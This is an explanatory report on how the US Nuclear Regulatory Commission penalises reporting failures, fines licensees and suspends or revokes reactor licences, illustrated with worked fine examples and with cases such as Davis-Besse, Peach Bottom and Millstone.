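Before deciding on a violation at level III or above, the NRC usually offers the licensee a conference, normally public, to discuss the facts and the corrective action. Some cases go instead to mediation, which is confidential, though the NRC normally publishes the settlement as a binding order. According to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), the revised policy states that the agency will typically seek broader corrective action in a settlement than it might get through the ordinary process. A licensee that settles may therefore avoid a fine but spend more on improvements.

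The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions against licensees, other organisations and individuals in 2025, down from 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Escalated actions include notices for white, yellow and red findings as well as those for severity levels I to III, so the total is not a count of serious reporting failures.

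### How the NRC calculates a fine

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Find the base amount.** This depends on the type of licensee and the severity level. Power reactors are in the most expensive group.
2. **Check the licensee's record.** The NRC looks for another escalated action in the past two years or since the last two inspections, whichever period is longer. If there was none and the violation is a non-wilful level III, skip step 3.
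3. **Decide whether the licensee earns credit for identifying the problem.** A licensee that finds a problem before it causes an event normally gets the credit, even if it missed earlier chances.
4. **Decide whether it earns credit for correcting the problem.** The correction must be prompt, and broad enough to prevent similar violations.
5. **Consider discretion.** The NRC can raise, lower or cancel the result.

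Steps 2 to 4 produce one of three results: no fine, the base amount or twice the base amount.

Identification credit is harder to judge when an event reveals the problem. The NRC asks how obvious the problem was, whether the licensee was looking for it, how much effort staff made to find the cause, and whether they had missed earlier chances. If an NRC inspector finds the problem, the licensee gets credit only if it could not reasonably have found the problem sooner. The licensee is responsible for presenting evidence of its efforts.

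Correction credit usually depends on whether the NRC had to push the licensee to respond thoroughly. To earn it, a company with several plants may also have to check the others for the same fault. Without this credit, the licensee owes at least the base amount unless the NRC uses its discretion.

The draft of the 2026 revision that Crowell marked up would make this credit harder to earn if the licensee had stayed silent about the problem. Under the previous text, if the NRC found the problem and the licensee got no identification credit, the NRC judged the speed of the correction from the day it told the licensee. Under the draft, the NRC would normally count from the day the licensee first became aware of the problem, whoever identified it. A licensee that had known for six months could no longer earn the credit by acting quickly once an inspector noticed.

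In step 5, the NRC may raise a fine if the violation was wilful, the licensee has performed poorly in the past, or the violation greatly increased risk. It may also waive the fine for a level II or III violation involving an old design or installation error if the licensee found the error through a voluntary review, routine checks were unlikely to reveal it, and the licensee corrects it fully. This gives licensees a reason to look for the hidden faults that NRC inspectors will now check for less often.

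### Example: a missing report with and without the credits

The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day for 2026, unchanged from the previous year, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). The example below uses that maximum as the level I base for a reactor. In the NRC's penalty table, level II carries 80 percent of the level I amount and level III carries 50 percent, which gives:

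- level I: $372,240;
- level II: $297,792;
- level III: $186,120.

Suppose a licensee's staff misread 10 CFR 50.73 and do not file an LER about a level III violation. The missing report is then also a level III violation. The fine for it would be:

| Situation | Prompt, thorough correction | Slow or narrow correction |
|---|---|---|
| No other recent escalated action | $0 | $186,120 |
| Another recent action, and the licensee's own audit finds the missing report | $0 | $186,120 |
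| Another recent action, and an NRC inspector finds the missing report, which the licensee should have noticed | $186,120 | $372,240 |

A licensee with a recent escalated enforcement action saves $186,120 by identifying a problem itself. A licensee with a clean record avoids a fine by correcting the problem quickly, whether it or the NRC found the problem.

The statutory maximum also reduces the effect of doubling fines for more serious violations. Doubling a level II fine would give $595,584, but the NRC cannot charge more than $372,240 per violation per day. A level I fine starts at about the maximum, so doubling it adds almost nothing.

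The NRC can also fine a licensee for each day a violation continues if the violation is level III or more severe and the licensee knew of it and had a clear chance to correct it but did not. Thirty days at the maximum would cost $11.2 million, but the daily fine can be lower. The staff must consult the commissioners before proposing daily fines.

### Duties that make reports trustworthy

Under 10 CFR 50.9, information that a licensee gives the NRC, or keeps because the NRC requires it, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. This applies to LERs, test records, performance indicators and answers during an inspection.

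The NRC makes some allowance for telephone reports, because the caller has little time to check the facts. It normally takes action over an inaccurate oral statement only if the speaker showed at least careless disregard or if the statement involved significant information from a licensee official. The NRC records all calls with its operations centre and keeps the recordings for a month, so staff can check what a caller said.

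If a licensee finds and corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information or questions it, the agency generally takes no action. If the NRC has already relied on the information, it normally takes some action even if the licensee corrects the error. The NRC would not normally cite a licensee for a statement that was accurate when made but that new information later disproves, as long as the licensee corrects it promptly. A shift manager can therefore report an early diagnosis and revise it later without much risk.

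A second rule, 10 CFR 50.5, applies to individual employees and contractors who deliberately cause a violation or submit information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters. The NRC can ban them from licensed work, normally for up to five years, and in significant cases permanently. For senior people responsible for serious violations, the NRC starts from a five-year ban, which it can lengthen or shorten. The Justice Department can also prosecute some violations.

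An employee who finds a false record may be the only person able to report it, so 10 CFR 50.7 forbids employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. The severity level depends largely on the rank of the manager who retaliated and what happened to the employee. If a low-level supervisor verbally reprimands a worker for raising a concern, the violation is level IV. If the supervisor suspends the worker without pay, it is level III. If an executive plays a significant part in the retaliation, the violation is at least level II, and it becomes level I if other employees across the site become less willing to speak up.

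To earn correction credit after retaliating against an employee, an employer normally has to compensate or otherwise help that employee and improve conditions for others who want to raise concerns. The draft 2026 revision also covers workers who report wrongdoing they took part in. The NRC would typically sanction them only if they were licensee officials, their conduct justified escalated action against the company, and they still worked or could work in the industry.

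### Actual cases

In 2020 the NRC proposed fines of $903,471 against the Tennessee Valley Authority over the 2015 startup of a reactor at its Watts Bar plant. The violations included giving the NRC inaccurate and incomplete information about what had happened. In 2021 the NRC proposed a fine of $150,000 against Florida Power & Light, after workers at the Turkey Point plant falsified or left out information about maintenance work in 2019.

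These cases involved false or incomplete information rather than a missed LER. An ordinary missed LER is much less likely to lead to a fine because it normally starts at level IV. The Davis-Besse case, for which the NRC proposed a record $5.45 million fine in 2005, also involved inaccurate information, but most of that fine was for operating the reactor with a leak.

### Does silence pay?

A single fine is small compared with the cost of a shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the maximum one-day fine equals about nine hours of sales. The NRC does not intend fines to put licensees out of business or make it harder for them to run their plants safely. It uses orders to stop operations.

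Suppose a licensee knows of a fault that will require a three-day shutdown if the NRC learns of it. Reporting the fault costs $2.88 million in lost sales. If it stays silent and the NRC finds out, the licensee loses the same sales and pays the maximum one-day fine, about $3.25 million in total. On these figures alone, staying silent has a lower expected cost unless the chance of discovery is above about 89 percent.

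Daily fines change the calculation. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the expected cost of silence equals the cost of reporting when the NRC fines the licensee for about 18 days:

0.3 × ($2.88 million + 18 × $0.372 million) = about $2.9 million.

A licensee cannot be sure that the NRC would impose daily fines, but it also cannot rule out something worse. If managers conceal a serious fault, the NRC may stop trusting the company's other reports and can issue an order against its licence. The fault may also cause an accident that costs far more than the shutdown.

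The managers who decide whether to report have more reason to be honest than the company's financial incentives alone would give them. If they conceal an event, the company keeps the revenue from continued operation, but they risk their careers and possibly prison. They usually also need several people to stay silent, including operators and mechanics whom the law protects if they speak up. These personal risks probably deter concealment more than the fines do.

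Licensees have less reason to hide faults they have already fixed. Reporting such a fault may bring an inspection and a finding, but it does not normally require a long shutdown. The NRC can even treat an employee's wilful violation as non-cited if the licensee finds it, promptly tells the agency and takes strong remedial action. The employee must normally have held a low-level job and acted alone, and the head of the enforcement office must approve.

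The remaining weakness is that the reporting penalties do little to make a licensee look for faults that nobody has found. This is particularly true for a licensee with a clean record, because identification credit may not reduce its fine.

### Example: a timely LER and a missed one

In the hypothetical event, auxiliary feedwater pump A contained the wrong part for 40 days, and the finding was white. The licensee files its LER on the 40-day condition within 60 days of Wednesday's discovery. The NRC issues a notice of violation for exceeding the 72-hour limit and for the inadequate test. These violations have no severity level because they are associated with the white finding. The licensee pays no fine because the violations did not have the kind of actual consequences that would justify one.

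If the licensee forgot to file the LER, the missing report would be a separate violation. The NRC would probably choose level IV, because its special inspectors already knew about the wrong part and the omission did not change the agency's response. The licensee could expect a non-cited violation if it filed the report and fixed the weakness in its reporting procedure. Plants with the same type of pump would still have waited longer for the details.

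Silence would matter more if the reactor had never tripped. Suppose a mechanic finds the wrong part during a voluntary check on day 40 and replaces it, and the NRC knows nothing about it. The results would depend on what the licensee did next:

| What the licensee does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Files a timely LER | White finding, no fine, and the plant can stay in column 1 |
| Misreads the rule and files nothing | Also a level III violation, because the report would have led to a substantial inquiry. No fine if the licensee has no other recent escalated action and corrects the mistake promptly |
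| A manager decides to hide the fault, and an inspector later discovers it | Also a level II violation. A base fine of $297,792 if the licensee then earns correction credit, or $372,240 if it does not, before any daily fines |

The manager could also receive a ban of up to five years. Since the mechanic has already replaced the part, hiding the problem would let the company avoid little more than the follow-up inspection and a white finding on its record.

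## When can the NRC halt a plant or take away its licence?

The NRC can stop a reactor or revoke its licence if the licensee breaks the rules, or if the agency learns something that would have justified refusing the licence. It can make an order effective at once if safety requires it or if the violation was wilful. No reportable event suspends a licence automatically. The NRC rarely uses these powers against power reactors, and it appears never to have revoked a power reactor's licence for safety violations. More often, a licensee agrees to keep a troubled plant shut, knowing that the NRC could order it to.

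### Grounds for revoking a licence

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now part of the U.S. Code, lets the NRC revoke a licence if:

- the licensee made a material false statement in its application or in a statement of fact that the NRC required;
- any "report, record, or inspection or other means" revealed conditions that would justify refusing a new licence;
- the licensee did not build or operate the plant as its permit, licence or technical specifications required;
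- the licensee violated the Act or any NRC regulation.

An LER can therefore supply the evidence for revocation even if the licensee has done nothing wrong. If a report showed that the land under a plant could not support it in an earthquake, the NRC could revoke the licence because it would not have granted one for that site. The last ground for revocation is so broad that forgetting to submit one LER would technically be enough, so the main limit on the NRC in practice is its own judgement.

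The matching NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.100 (*Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*), gives nearly the same grounds but also lets the NRC use them to suspend or modify a licence, in whole or in part. For example, the NRC could let a company keep its licence but limit the reactor to half power.

After the NRC revokes a licence, someone still has to cool and guard the fuel. The Act allows the NRC to take back the fuel immediately after revocation. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health and safety, the agency can enter the plant and operate it before completing the usual procedures, but it must pay for using the plant. Suspension is usually more practical because the licensee stays responsible for the fuel, and the NRC is not set up to run power plants.

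### Notice and a chance to comply

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires an agency to take two steps before it begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)). The agency must tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct might justify the action. It must then give the licensee an opportunity to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying.

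The rule has exceptions for wilful violations and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires faster action. For example, a licensee that overlooked a required test of 20 valves would normally get the chance to test them before the NRC moved against its licence. It would have no such right if it had invented the test results or if the untested valves posed an immediate danger.

Section 186 requires the NRC to follow this procedure when it revokes any licence. For licences to hold special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, the NRC has also written the rule and its exceptions into its regulations, as FindLaw's *Modification and revocation of licenses* shows.

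### How an order works

The NRC modifies, suspends or revokes a licence by issuing an order under 10 CFR 2.202 (eCFR, *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order*). In the order, the NRC must describe the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts that justify it, and the action the NRC intends to take. The licensee has 20 days to answer under oath, unless the order sets a different deadline. It must admit or deny each allegation, and it can demand a hearing. Anyone else the order may harm can also request one.

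The licensee can instead consent to the order. It then gives up its right to a hearing and to challenge the order in court, and the order is as binding as one issued after a hearing. An order that records an agreed settlement is called a confirmatory order. The NRC issued three in 2024, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

An order that imposes a new requirement on an existing plant may also be a backfit, a change to what the NRC previously accepted. Unless the licensee consents, the backfitting rule generally requires the agency to show that the safety benefit justifies the cost. The agency does not have to weigh costs when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

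### Orders that take effect at once

A licensee normally has the opportunity for a hearing before an order takes effect. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful. The licensee must then comply before it can contest the order at a hearing.

It can ask the presiding officer, usually a board of administrative judges, to set aside the order's immediate effect. The process works as follows:

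1. The licensee files a motion, with evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".
2. NRC staff respond within five days.
3. The presiding officer decides whether there is adequate evidence for the order and for its immediate effect. The staff have to persuade the officer on both points.

The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified who has to prove what when a licensee challenges an order that takes effect immediately. The procedure still strongly favours keeping the order in force. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering the challenge, and a ruling for the licensee has no effect until the commissioners have considered it.

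The NRC justified this approach by arguing that public safety must outweigh private interests and that an accelerated hearing is the fairest way to protect the recipient. But even a fast hearing can be expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells $960,000 of electricity a day would lose $24 million if its owner took 20 days to file the motion and the staff took five to respond.

A mistaken order can also do lasting harm. In January 2006 the NRC barred a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect. A licensing board set the ban aside in 2009, after he had served most of it.

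The NRC has since set firmer schedules for other hearings. Under a rule published on November 3, 2026, it aims to complete contested licensing hearings within about 11 to 13.5 months, or under six months for the simplest applications. The rule's three new hearing tracks exclude enforcement cases, according to the National Law Review. An applicant for a new reactor will therefore have a clearer timetable than a company whose reactor the NRC has shut down, which is entitled only to an "expeditious" hearing.

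### The tools the NRC uses more often

Several less drastic measures can keep a plant shut or prepare the way for an order:

| Tool | What it does | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Requires the licensee to answer allegations before the NRC decides whether to issue an order | The licensee must answer, but the demand does not change its licence |
| Confirmatory action letter | Records what the licensee has agreed to do, such as staying shut until the NRC concurs with a restart | No, but the NRC can order the licensee to do the same things |
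| Restart panel | Oversees a shut plant and tracks the problems it must fix | Not by itself |
| Confirmatory order | Turns agreed commitments into legal requirements | Yes |

A licensee must answer a demand for information under oath, normally within 20 days. Anyone else who receives one, such as a contractor, can decline to answer if they give reasons. According to Chilk's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*, the commissioners decided that recipients need not be offered a hearing, because a demand does not affect a licence in the way an order can.

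With a confirmatory action letter, the NRC can get a commitment from a licensee within hours without having to prove a violation, and the licensee avoids a formal order. Under its 2025 Enforcement Policy, the NRC expects licensees to keep these commitments and will consider issuing an order if they do not.

Anyone whose interest may be affected has a right to a hearing when the NRC suspends or amends a licence, but normally not when it issues a confirmatory action letter. The NRC used such a letter to hold both reactors shut at the San Onofre plant in California after a tube leaked in one of its new steam generators in January 2012. In May 2013 a licensing board ruled that the process amounted to a licence amendment, so opponents were entitled to a hearing. The owner announced the plant's permanent closure the next month, and the commissioners later vacated the ruling because the closure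 had ended the dispute.

The NRC can set up a restart panel when a plant is shut because of serious performance or operating problems. The plant leaves the normal action matrix, and managers from the NRC's regional office and headquarters oversee it instead. They keep a list of problems that the licensee must fix, direct the inspections and advise on whether the plant is ready to restart. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska shut for refuelling in April 2011, then suffered a flood and an electrical fire. It restarted under a panel's oversight in December 2013.

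### Three Mile Island Unit 1, Peach Bottom and Millstone

Three Mile Island Unit 1 was already shut for refuelling when Unit 2 had its accident in March 1979. On July 2 the NRC ordered the company to keep Unit 1 shut until further notice. Unit 1 had not failed, but it had a similar design and the same management. The hearings on restarting it grew as new problems emerged, including operators cheating in their licensing exams and corrosion in the steam generators. The commissioners voted to allow a restart in May 1985, and after a court challenge the reactor started again that October, more than six years after the order. The NRC issued the order because of the accident, which the company had reported by telephone but which the agency would have found out about anyway.

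In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators had been sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. Neither the company's reports nor the resident inspectors had alerted the agency. A week later, on March 31, the NRC issued an immediately effective order against both units, although neither reactor had failed. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling, but Unit 3 had to stop. According to the order, operators had slept or been inattentive from time to time for at least five months, and shift managers knew or should have known. Unit 2 restarted in the spring of 1989 and Unit 3 in December of that year.

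The process at Millstone in Connecticut began when George Galatis, an engineer, objected to how Unit 1 handled used fuel. During refuelling, the plant moved the entire core into a storage pool, although its safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only part of the core. In August 1995, Galatis and a campaign group petitioned the NRC to suspend the unit's licence. Later reviews and inspections found that all three reactors differed from their approved designs in many ways.

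The company shut down the reactors without an order from the NRC. It stopped Unit 1 for refuelling in November 1995 and the other two in February and March 1996 because of equipment problems. The NRC then required a vote by its commissioners before any of the reactors could restart. That year it also ordered an independent check of the plant's design and outside oversight of how the company treated employees who raised concerns. Unit 3 returned to service in mid-1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again.

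The three cases therefore began with an accident, a tip and a whistleblower, not with required reports. Three prominent cases are too few to show how often reports lead to a long shutdown, but they suggest that the NRC is most willing to stop a plant when it loses confidence in the people running it. Equipment reports may reveal such problems only indirectly, because an LER would describe a failed valve but not a night shift sleeping on the job.

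### Reactor licences and materials licences

The NRC has revoked the licences of smaller users of radioactive material, such as companies that use it to inspect welds. It also issues orders to licensees that do not pay their fees. In January 1993 it suspended the licence of Oncology Services Corporation, which ran cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. A radioactive source had broken off inside a patient, who died, and the staff did not realise it was missing until it set off alarms at a waste company.

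Materials licensees also received 46 of the NRC's 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, while operating reactors received 23, according to Morgan Lewis. The NRC did not propose a fine for any reactor licensee that year. There are thousands of materials licensees and only 95 operating reactors, so these counts do not show that materials licensees behave worse.

A materials licence is also much easier to take away than a reactor licence. A weld inspection company can transfer its radioactive source to another licence holder within days, and its customers can hire someone else. A reactor's owner cannot transfer a core full of hot fuel so easily, and the region may need the electricity.

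No power reactor seems close to losing its licence. All 95 were in the two best columns of the action matrix for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

### Should some events suspend a licence automatically?

Licences already require some shutdowns without an NRC order, such as when a repair takes longer than the technical specifications allow. For a few rare events, the licensee also needs the NRC's agreement before it can restart:

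- **A breached safety limit.** Under 10 CFR 50.36, the licensee must shut the reactor down if it exceeds one of the limits that protect the physical barriers around the fuel, such as the maximum pressure in the cooling system. It cannot restart without the NRC's authorisation.
- **A strong earthquake.** If the shaking exceeds a set level, the licensee must shut down and show the NRC that the plant has no damage that matters to safety. Both reactors at North Anna in Virginia tripped during an earthquake in August 2011, and the NRC approved their restart in November.

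In these cases the licence stays in force, and the restriction applies only to running the reactor. In all other cases, the NRC decides whether the plant may keep running. Its 2025 policy lets it permit continued operation if a violation adds little risk. It may demand a shutdown if the public no longer has adequate protection, or if the licensee's controls have failed so badly that the NRC doubts the licensee can provide that protection.

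This discretion makes sense because most reportable events are not dangerous enough to justify stopping a plant, and some are already over when the licensee calls. Shutting down also has risks, because it changes conditions throughout the plant and removes a large source of power from the grid. During a severe storm, the NRC may decide not to enforce a technical specification for a short time so that a plant can keep running. NRC staff must consult the commissioners before any action that requires weighing the dangers of stopping a plant against those of letting it run.

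Automatic suspension would also discourage reporting. If a 1,000-megawatt plant were suspended for ten days each time it reported the loss of a safety function, it would lose $9.6 million in sales per suspension, about 26 times the maximum one-day fine for hiding the loss of function. Licensees would have a strong reason to interpret the reporting rules narrowly and to avoid looking for faults.

The main argument against discretion is that officials may hesitate when they most need to act. The cost of a shutdown is immediate and certain, while the accident it might prevent will probably not happen. An official who stops a safe plant will face complaints from its owner and perhaps from Congress, but will usually face no consequences for letting a dangerous plant run. In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse but never issued it.

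Outsiders can do little if the NRC decides not to act. Anyone can ask the agency under 10 CFR 2.206 to suspend or revoke a licence, and the responsible office must give reasons if it refuses. The person who asked cannot appeal to the commissioners, though the commissioners have 25 days to review the refusal if they choose to. Federal courts have generally declined to review such refusals.

Discretion can also make enforcement less predictable. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists a new instruction not to cite certain violations of the fire-protection and telephone-reporting rules that involve poorly coordinated circuit breakers and similar devices. The instruction may be sensible, but someone who read only the rules would not know about it.

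On balance, the case against automatically suspending licences is strong for most reportable events, because the reporting triggers are deliberately broad. It is weaker for events that are rare, easy to measure and closely tied to serious damage. The safety-limit and earthquake rules show that a regulator can require a halt after such events without making licensees afraid to report ordinary faults.

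### Example: the licence after the 02:00 trip

In the hypothetical event, the NRC takes no action against the licence. The finding on auxiliary feedwater pump A is white, the licensee has replaced the wrong part, and pump B was available throughout. The licensee must still repair pump A before restarting, even if the NRC doesn't tell it to, because the licence's technical specifications normally require both pumps to work before the reactor returns to power.

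If the special inspectors learned that a maintenance manager had known about the wrong part for three weeks and told workers to keep quiet, the violation would be wilful. The NRC could then suspend the licence immediately, without first offering a chance to comply.

The NRC would more likely ask the licensee to keep the plant shut while the licensee checked other safety equipment for wrong parts, and record the agreement in a confirmatory action letter. It could also demand that the licensee explain under oath why the NRC should trust its other maintenance records. The NRC would probably issue an order if the licensee refused to keep the plant shut, or if the checks found similar defects that managers had also hidden.

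## What did the process catch and miss at Davis-Besse?

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel at the top of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel liner, about a third of an inch thick, held in the cooling water. The licensee had reported the underlying leak on time, and the NRC sent a team within a week of hearing about the hole. But the steel had been corroding for at least four years, and plant staff and NRC inspectors had seen the signs without recognising them. In late 2001 the NRC had drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection, but dropped it after the licensee's employees gave the agency false information.

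### How the acid reached the steel

The licensee was FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. Davis-Besse has a pressurised-water reactor, whose steel vessel has a removable lid called the vessel head. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the head for the machinery that moves the control rods. The nozzles were made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack after years of stress in hot water.

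The cooling water contains boric acid because boron helps control the chain reaction. Water that escapes through a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry, harmless crystals. If some of it stays liquid, the acid becomes more concentrated and can corrode carbon steel quickly. Two licensees found significant corrosion on their vessel heads in 1987. An industry study then concluded that the acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. At that rate, the acid would get through Davis-Besse's 6.63-inch head in about 20 months.

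The NRC was more worried that a nozzle could break off. In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles instead of along them, which can cause such a break. If a nozzle broke off, the pressure inside the vessel would eject it, and cooling water would pour out of the hole.

### The shutdown order that the NRC drafted

In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin about the cracks. It asked the licensees of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown. The licensees of ten reactors agreed to the date, and the licensee of an eleventh, D.C. Cook unit 2 in Michigan, offered mid-January. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for Davis-Besse's next refuelling outage, which would begin on March 31, 2002.

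A bulletin requires a licensee to respond but not to inspect, so the NRC needed an order to force an earlier shutdown. The NRC had strong indirect evidence of a leak at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. The technical specifications prohibited any leak through the pressure boundary, which consists of the vessel and connected parts that hold the pressurised water.

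The agency nevertheless decided that it could not order a shutdown over a leak without direct proof, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down. Staff instead based the draft order on a potentially hazardous condition. They had concluded in September that running the reactor past December would satisfy only one of the five safety principles they were using.

At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. FirstEnergy replied the next day with several offers, including to:

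- shut down by February 16 instead of March 31;
- lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to slow the cracking;
- assign an operator to start emergency cooling after an accident.

The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials considered the measures "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff gave more weight to the operator, but after approving the delay, they learned that this person would also have other duties.

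The NRC had made a risk estimate as well. It put the yearly chance of a nozzle failure that drained cooling water at 0.02, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at 0.0027. The added risk was therefore

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year,

or 54 in a million. The agency generally refused licence changes that added ten in a million or more. For the seven-week delay alone, its written assessment gave about five in a million, ten times the level that its guidance suggested for temporarily relaxing a technical specification. (A simple conversion of the yearly figure gives nearly seven in a million.) NRC officials told GAO that the delay was short and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

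GAO's consultants found a more basic fault in the estimate, which covered broken nozzles but not corrosion. They also thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown that the number was of little use.

FirstEnergy later admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The employees were trying to persuade the agency that the reactor was safe to run beyond December 31, 2001. It is hard to know what the NRC would have decided if they had been truthful, because the agency already expected cracks, and the number of cracked nozzles later matched its staff's analyses.

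An order would have stopped the reactor about seven weeks earlier, but it would not have prevented the hole, which had been growing for years. The compromise date of February 16 may still have mattered, because FirstEnergy originally planned to run the reactor six weeks longer. The NRC estimated in 2004 that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months after February 16 before the head failed.

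### From the phone call to the criminal case

The main dates come from the inspection team's report, NRC (2002), and the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 16, 2002 | FirstEnergy shuts the reactor down for refuelling and inspection |
| February 27 | Tests confirm a leak, and FirstEnergy phones the NRC the same afternoon |
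| March 5–8 | Workers find the hole and FirstEnergy tells the NRC |
| March 12 | The NRC sends an augmented inspection team, the middle of its three levels of response |
| March 13 | In a confirmatory action letter, the NRC records that FirstEnergy needs its approval to restart |
| March 18 | The NRC asks other licensees about the condition of their vessel heads |
| April 28 | The 60-day limit for an LER on the leak expires |
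| 2003 | The NRC grades FirstEnergy's failure red, the worst colour |
| March 2004 | The NRC approves the restart |
| 2005 | The NRC proposes a fine of $5.45 million and bans three people from licensed work |
| January 2006 | The NRC bans a fourth person, a grand jury indicts three people, and FirstEnergy agrees to pay $28 million to defer prosecution |

The telephone rule worked for the leak. The licensee had eight hours to call, because the leak counted as serious degradation of a safety barrier. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 6, 2002* (2002) shows that ultrasonic tests confirmed the leak at 13:30 on February 27 and that the licensee called at 15:42.

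Nobody knew about the hole at that point. On March 5 a machine repairing nozzle 3 twisted unexpectedly, and the nozzle tipped against its neighbour because the steel that should have held it was gone. The discovery was partly luck, though workers were starting to wash old acid deposits off the head and would probably have seen the hole soon anyway. The hole covered about 30 square inches, and the liner beneath it had bulged by about an eighth of an inch.

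Official accounts differ on when workers found the hole, so it is unclear whether FirstEnergy reported it within eight hours. The NRC's inspection team recorded a first notice to the agency on March 6, while the NRC's *Significant Metal Loss in Reactor Vessel Head (Update)* gives March 8. The NRC acted quickly whichever date is right. Its team presented its findings in public on April 5, three weeks before the LER on the leak was due, so the written report could have added little to the agency's first response.

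A restart panel then oversaw the plant. FirstEnergy replaced the vessel head and the plant's managers, and the two-year shutdown cost it about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement electricity. The fine and the $28 million settlement together equaled about 5 percent of that. Most of the $640 million loss resulted from neglect rather than dishonesty, because an inspection in December would have revealed the same hole.

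Two of the three criminal defendants, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, were convicted of concealing a material fact and making false statements. The jury acquitted the third. Both convicted men received three years' probation and a fine, and an appeals court upheld their convictions in 2010. Geisen was the former employee whose industry ban a licensing board set aside in 2009, after his conviction. The board found that the NRC had not shown, even on the balance of probabilities, that he knew his information was false.

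### Why earlier signs produced no decisive report

FirstEnergy and the NRC had several clues before 2002:

| Sign | What people saw | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | It rose from at most 0.06 gallons a minute before mid-1998 to 0.15–0.25 after repairs in 1999 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Acid on the containment building's air coolers | FirstEnergy cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, after seldom needing to before | Cleaning became routine maintenance |
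| Clogged radiation monitors | Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust | NRC inspectors called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Rust-coloured acid on the vessel head | FirstEnergy photographed it in April 2000 | Staff planned to clean the head but did not finish |

None of these observations clearly met a reporting trigger by itself. A faulty relief valve explained much of the water lost in 1998 and 1999, which made it easier to overlook the rest. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, which is 36 gallons a day but only a fortieth of the limit for unidentified leaks.

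The leak was a reportable violation all along, but the reporting deadlines run from discovery, and nobody had identified its source. The duty to report events therefore could not reveal the damage until someone recognised it.

David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that FirstEnergy had failed to report earlier signs of corrosion to the NRC. His criticism of the company's openness may be fair, but NRC inspectors had seen several of the signs themselves. Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy acknowledged its staff had recognised each problem but not how significant the problems were together.

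The company also had reasons not to inspect and clean the vessel head more thoroughly. For more than a decade, it put off a modification that would have given staff better access to the head, mainly because the work was expensive, so they had to inspect and clean through small openings called mouse-holes. In 2000, they removed only as much boric acid as the restart schedule allowed. After the 2002 shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of it from the head.

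Reports from other plants also gave an incomplete warning. The NRC's lessons-learned task force, which reviewed the case in 2002, used LERs as its main source on past acid leaks. According to the NRC, the task force had to add two cases of corroded vessel heads that no LER had recorded.

### Why the NRC did not act on what it knew

The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the coolers, the filters and the rising leak rate. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of them the photographs of the head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant. The regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's examination of the head that spring did not know about the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid.

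Specialists elsewhere in the agency knew more. A 1994 internal memo concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the vessel head, but that it would take at least six to nine years for the damage to threaten the head's strength. Foreign regulators and operators were more cautious. France required extensive nozzle inspections at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the heads it considered most vulnerable before finding any cracks.

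Several decisions made it harder for the NRC to connect the inspectors' observations with the specialists' knowledge:

- In 1999 the NRC closed the office that analysed operating experience and moved its work elsewhere.
- In 2000 it dropped its inspection procedure for acid corrosion programmes, which inspectors had rarely used.
- The regional post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000.
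- The new Reactor Oversight Process limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the leakage no longer appeared in them.

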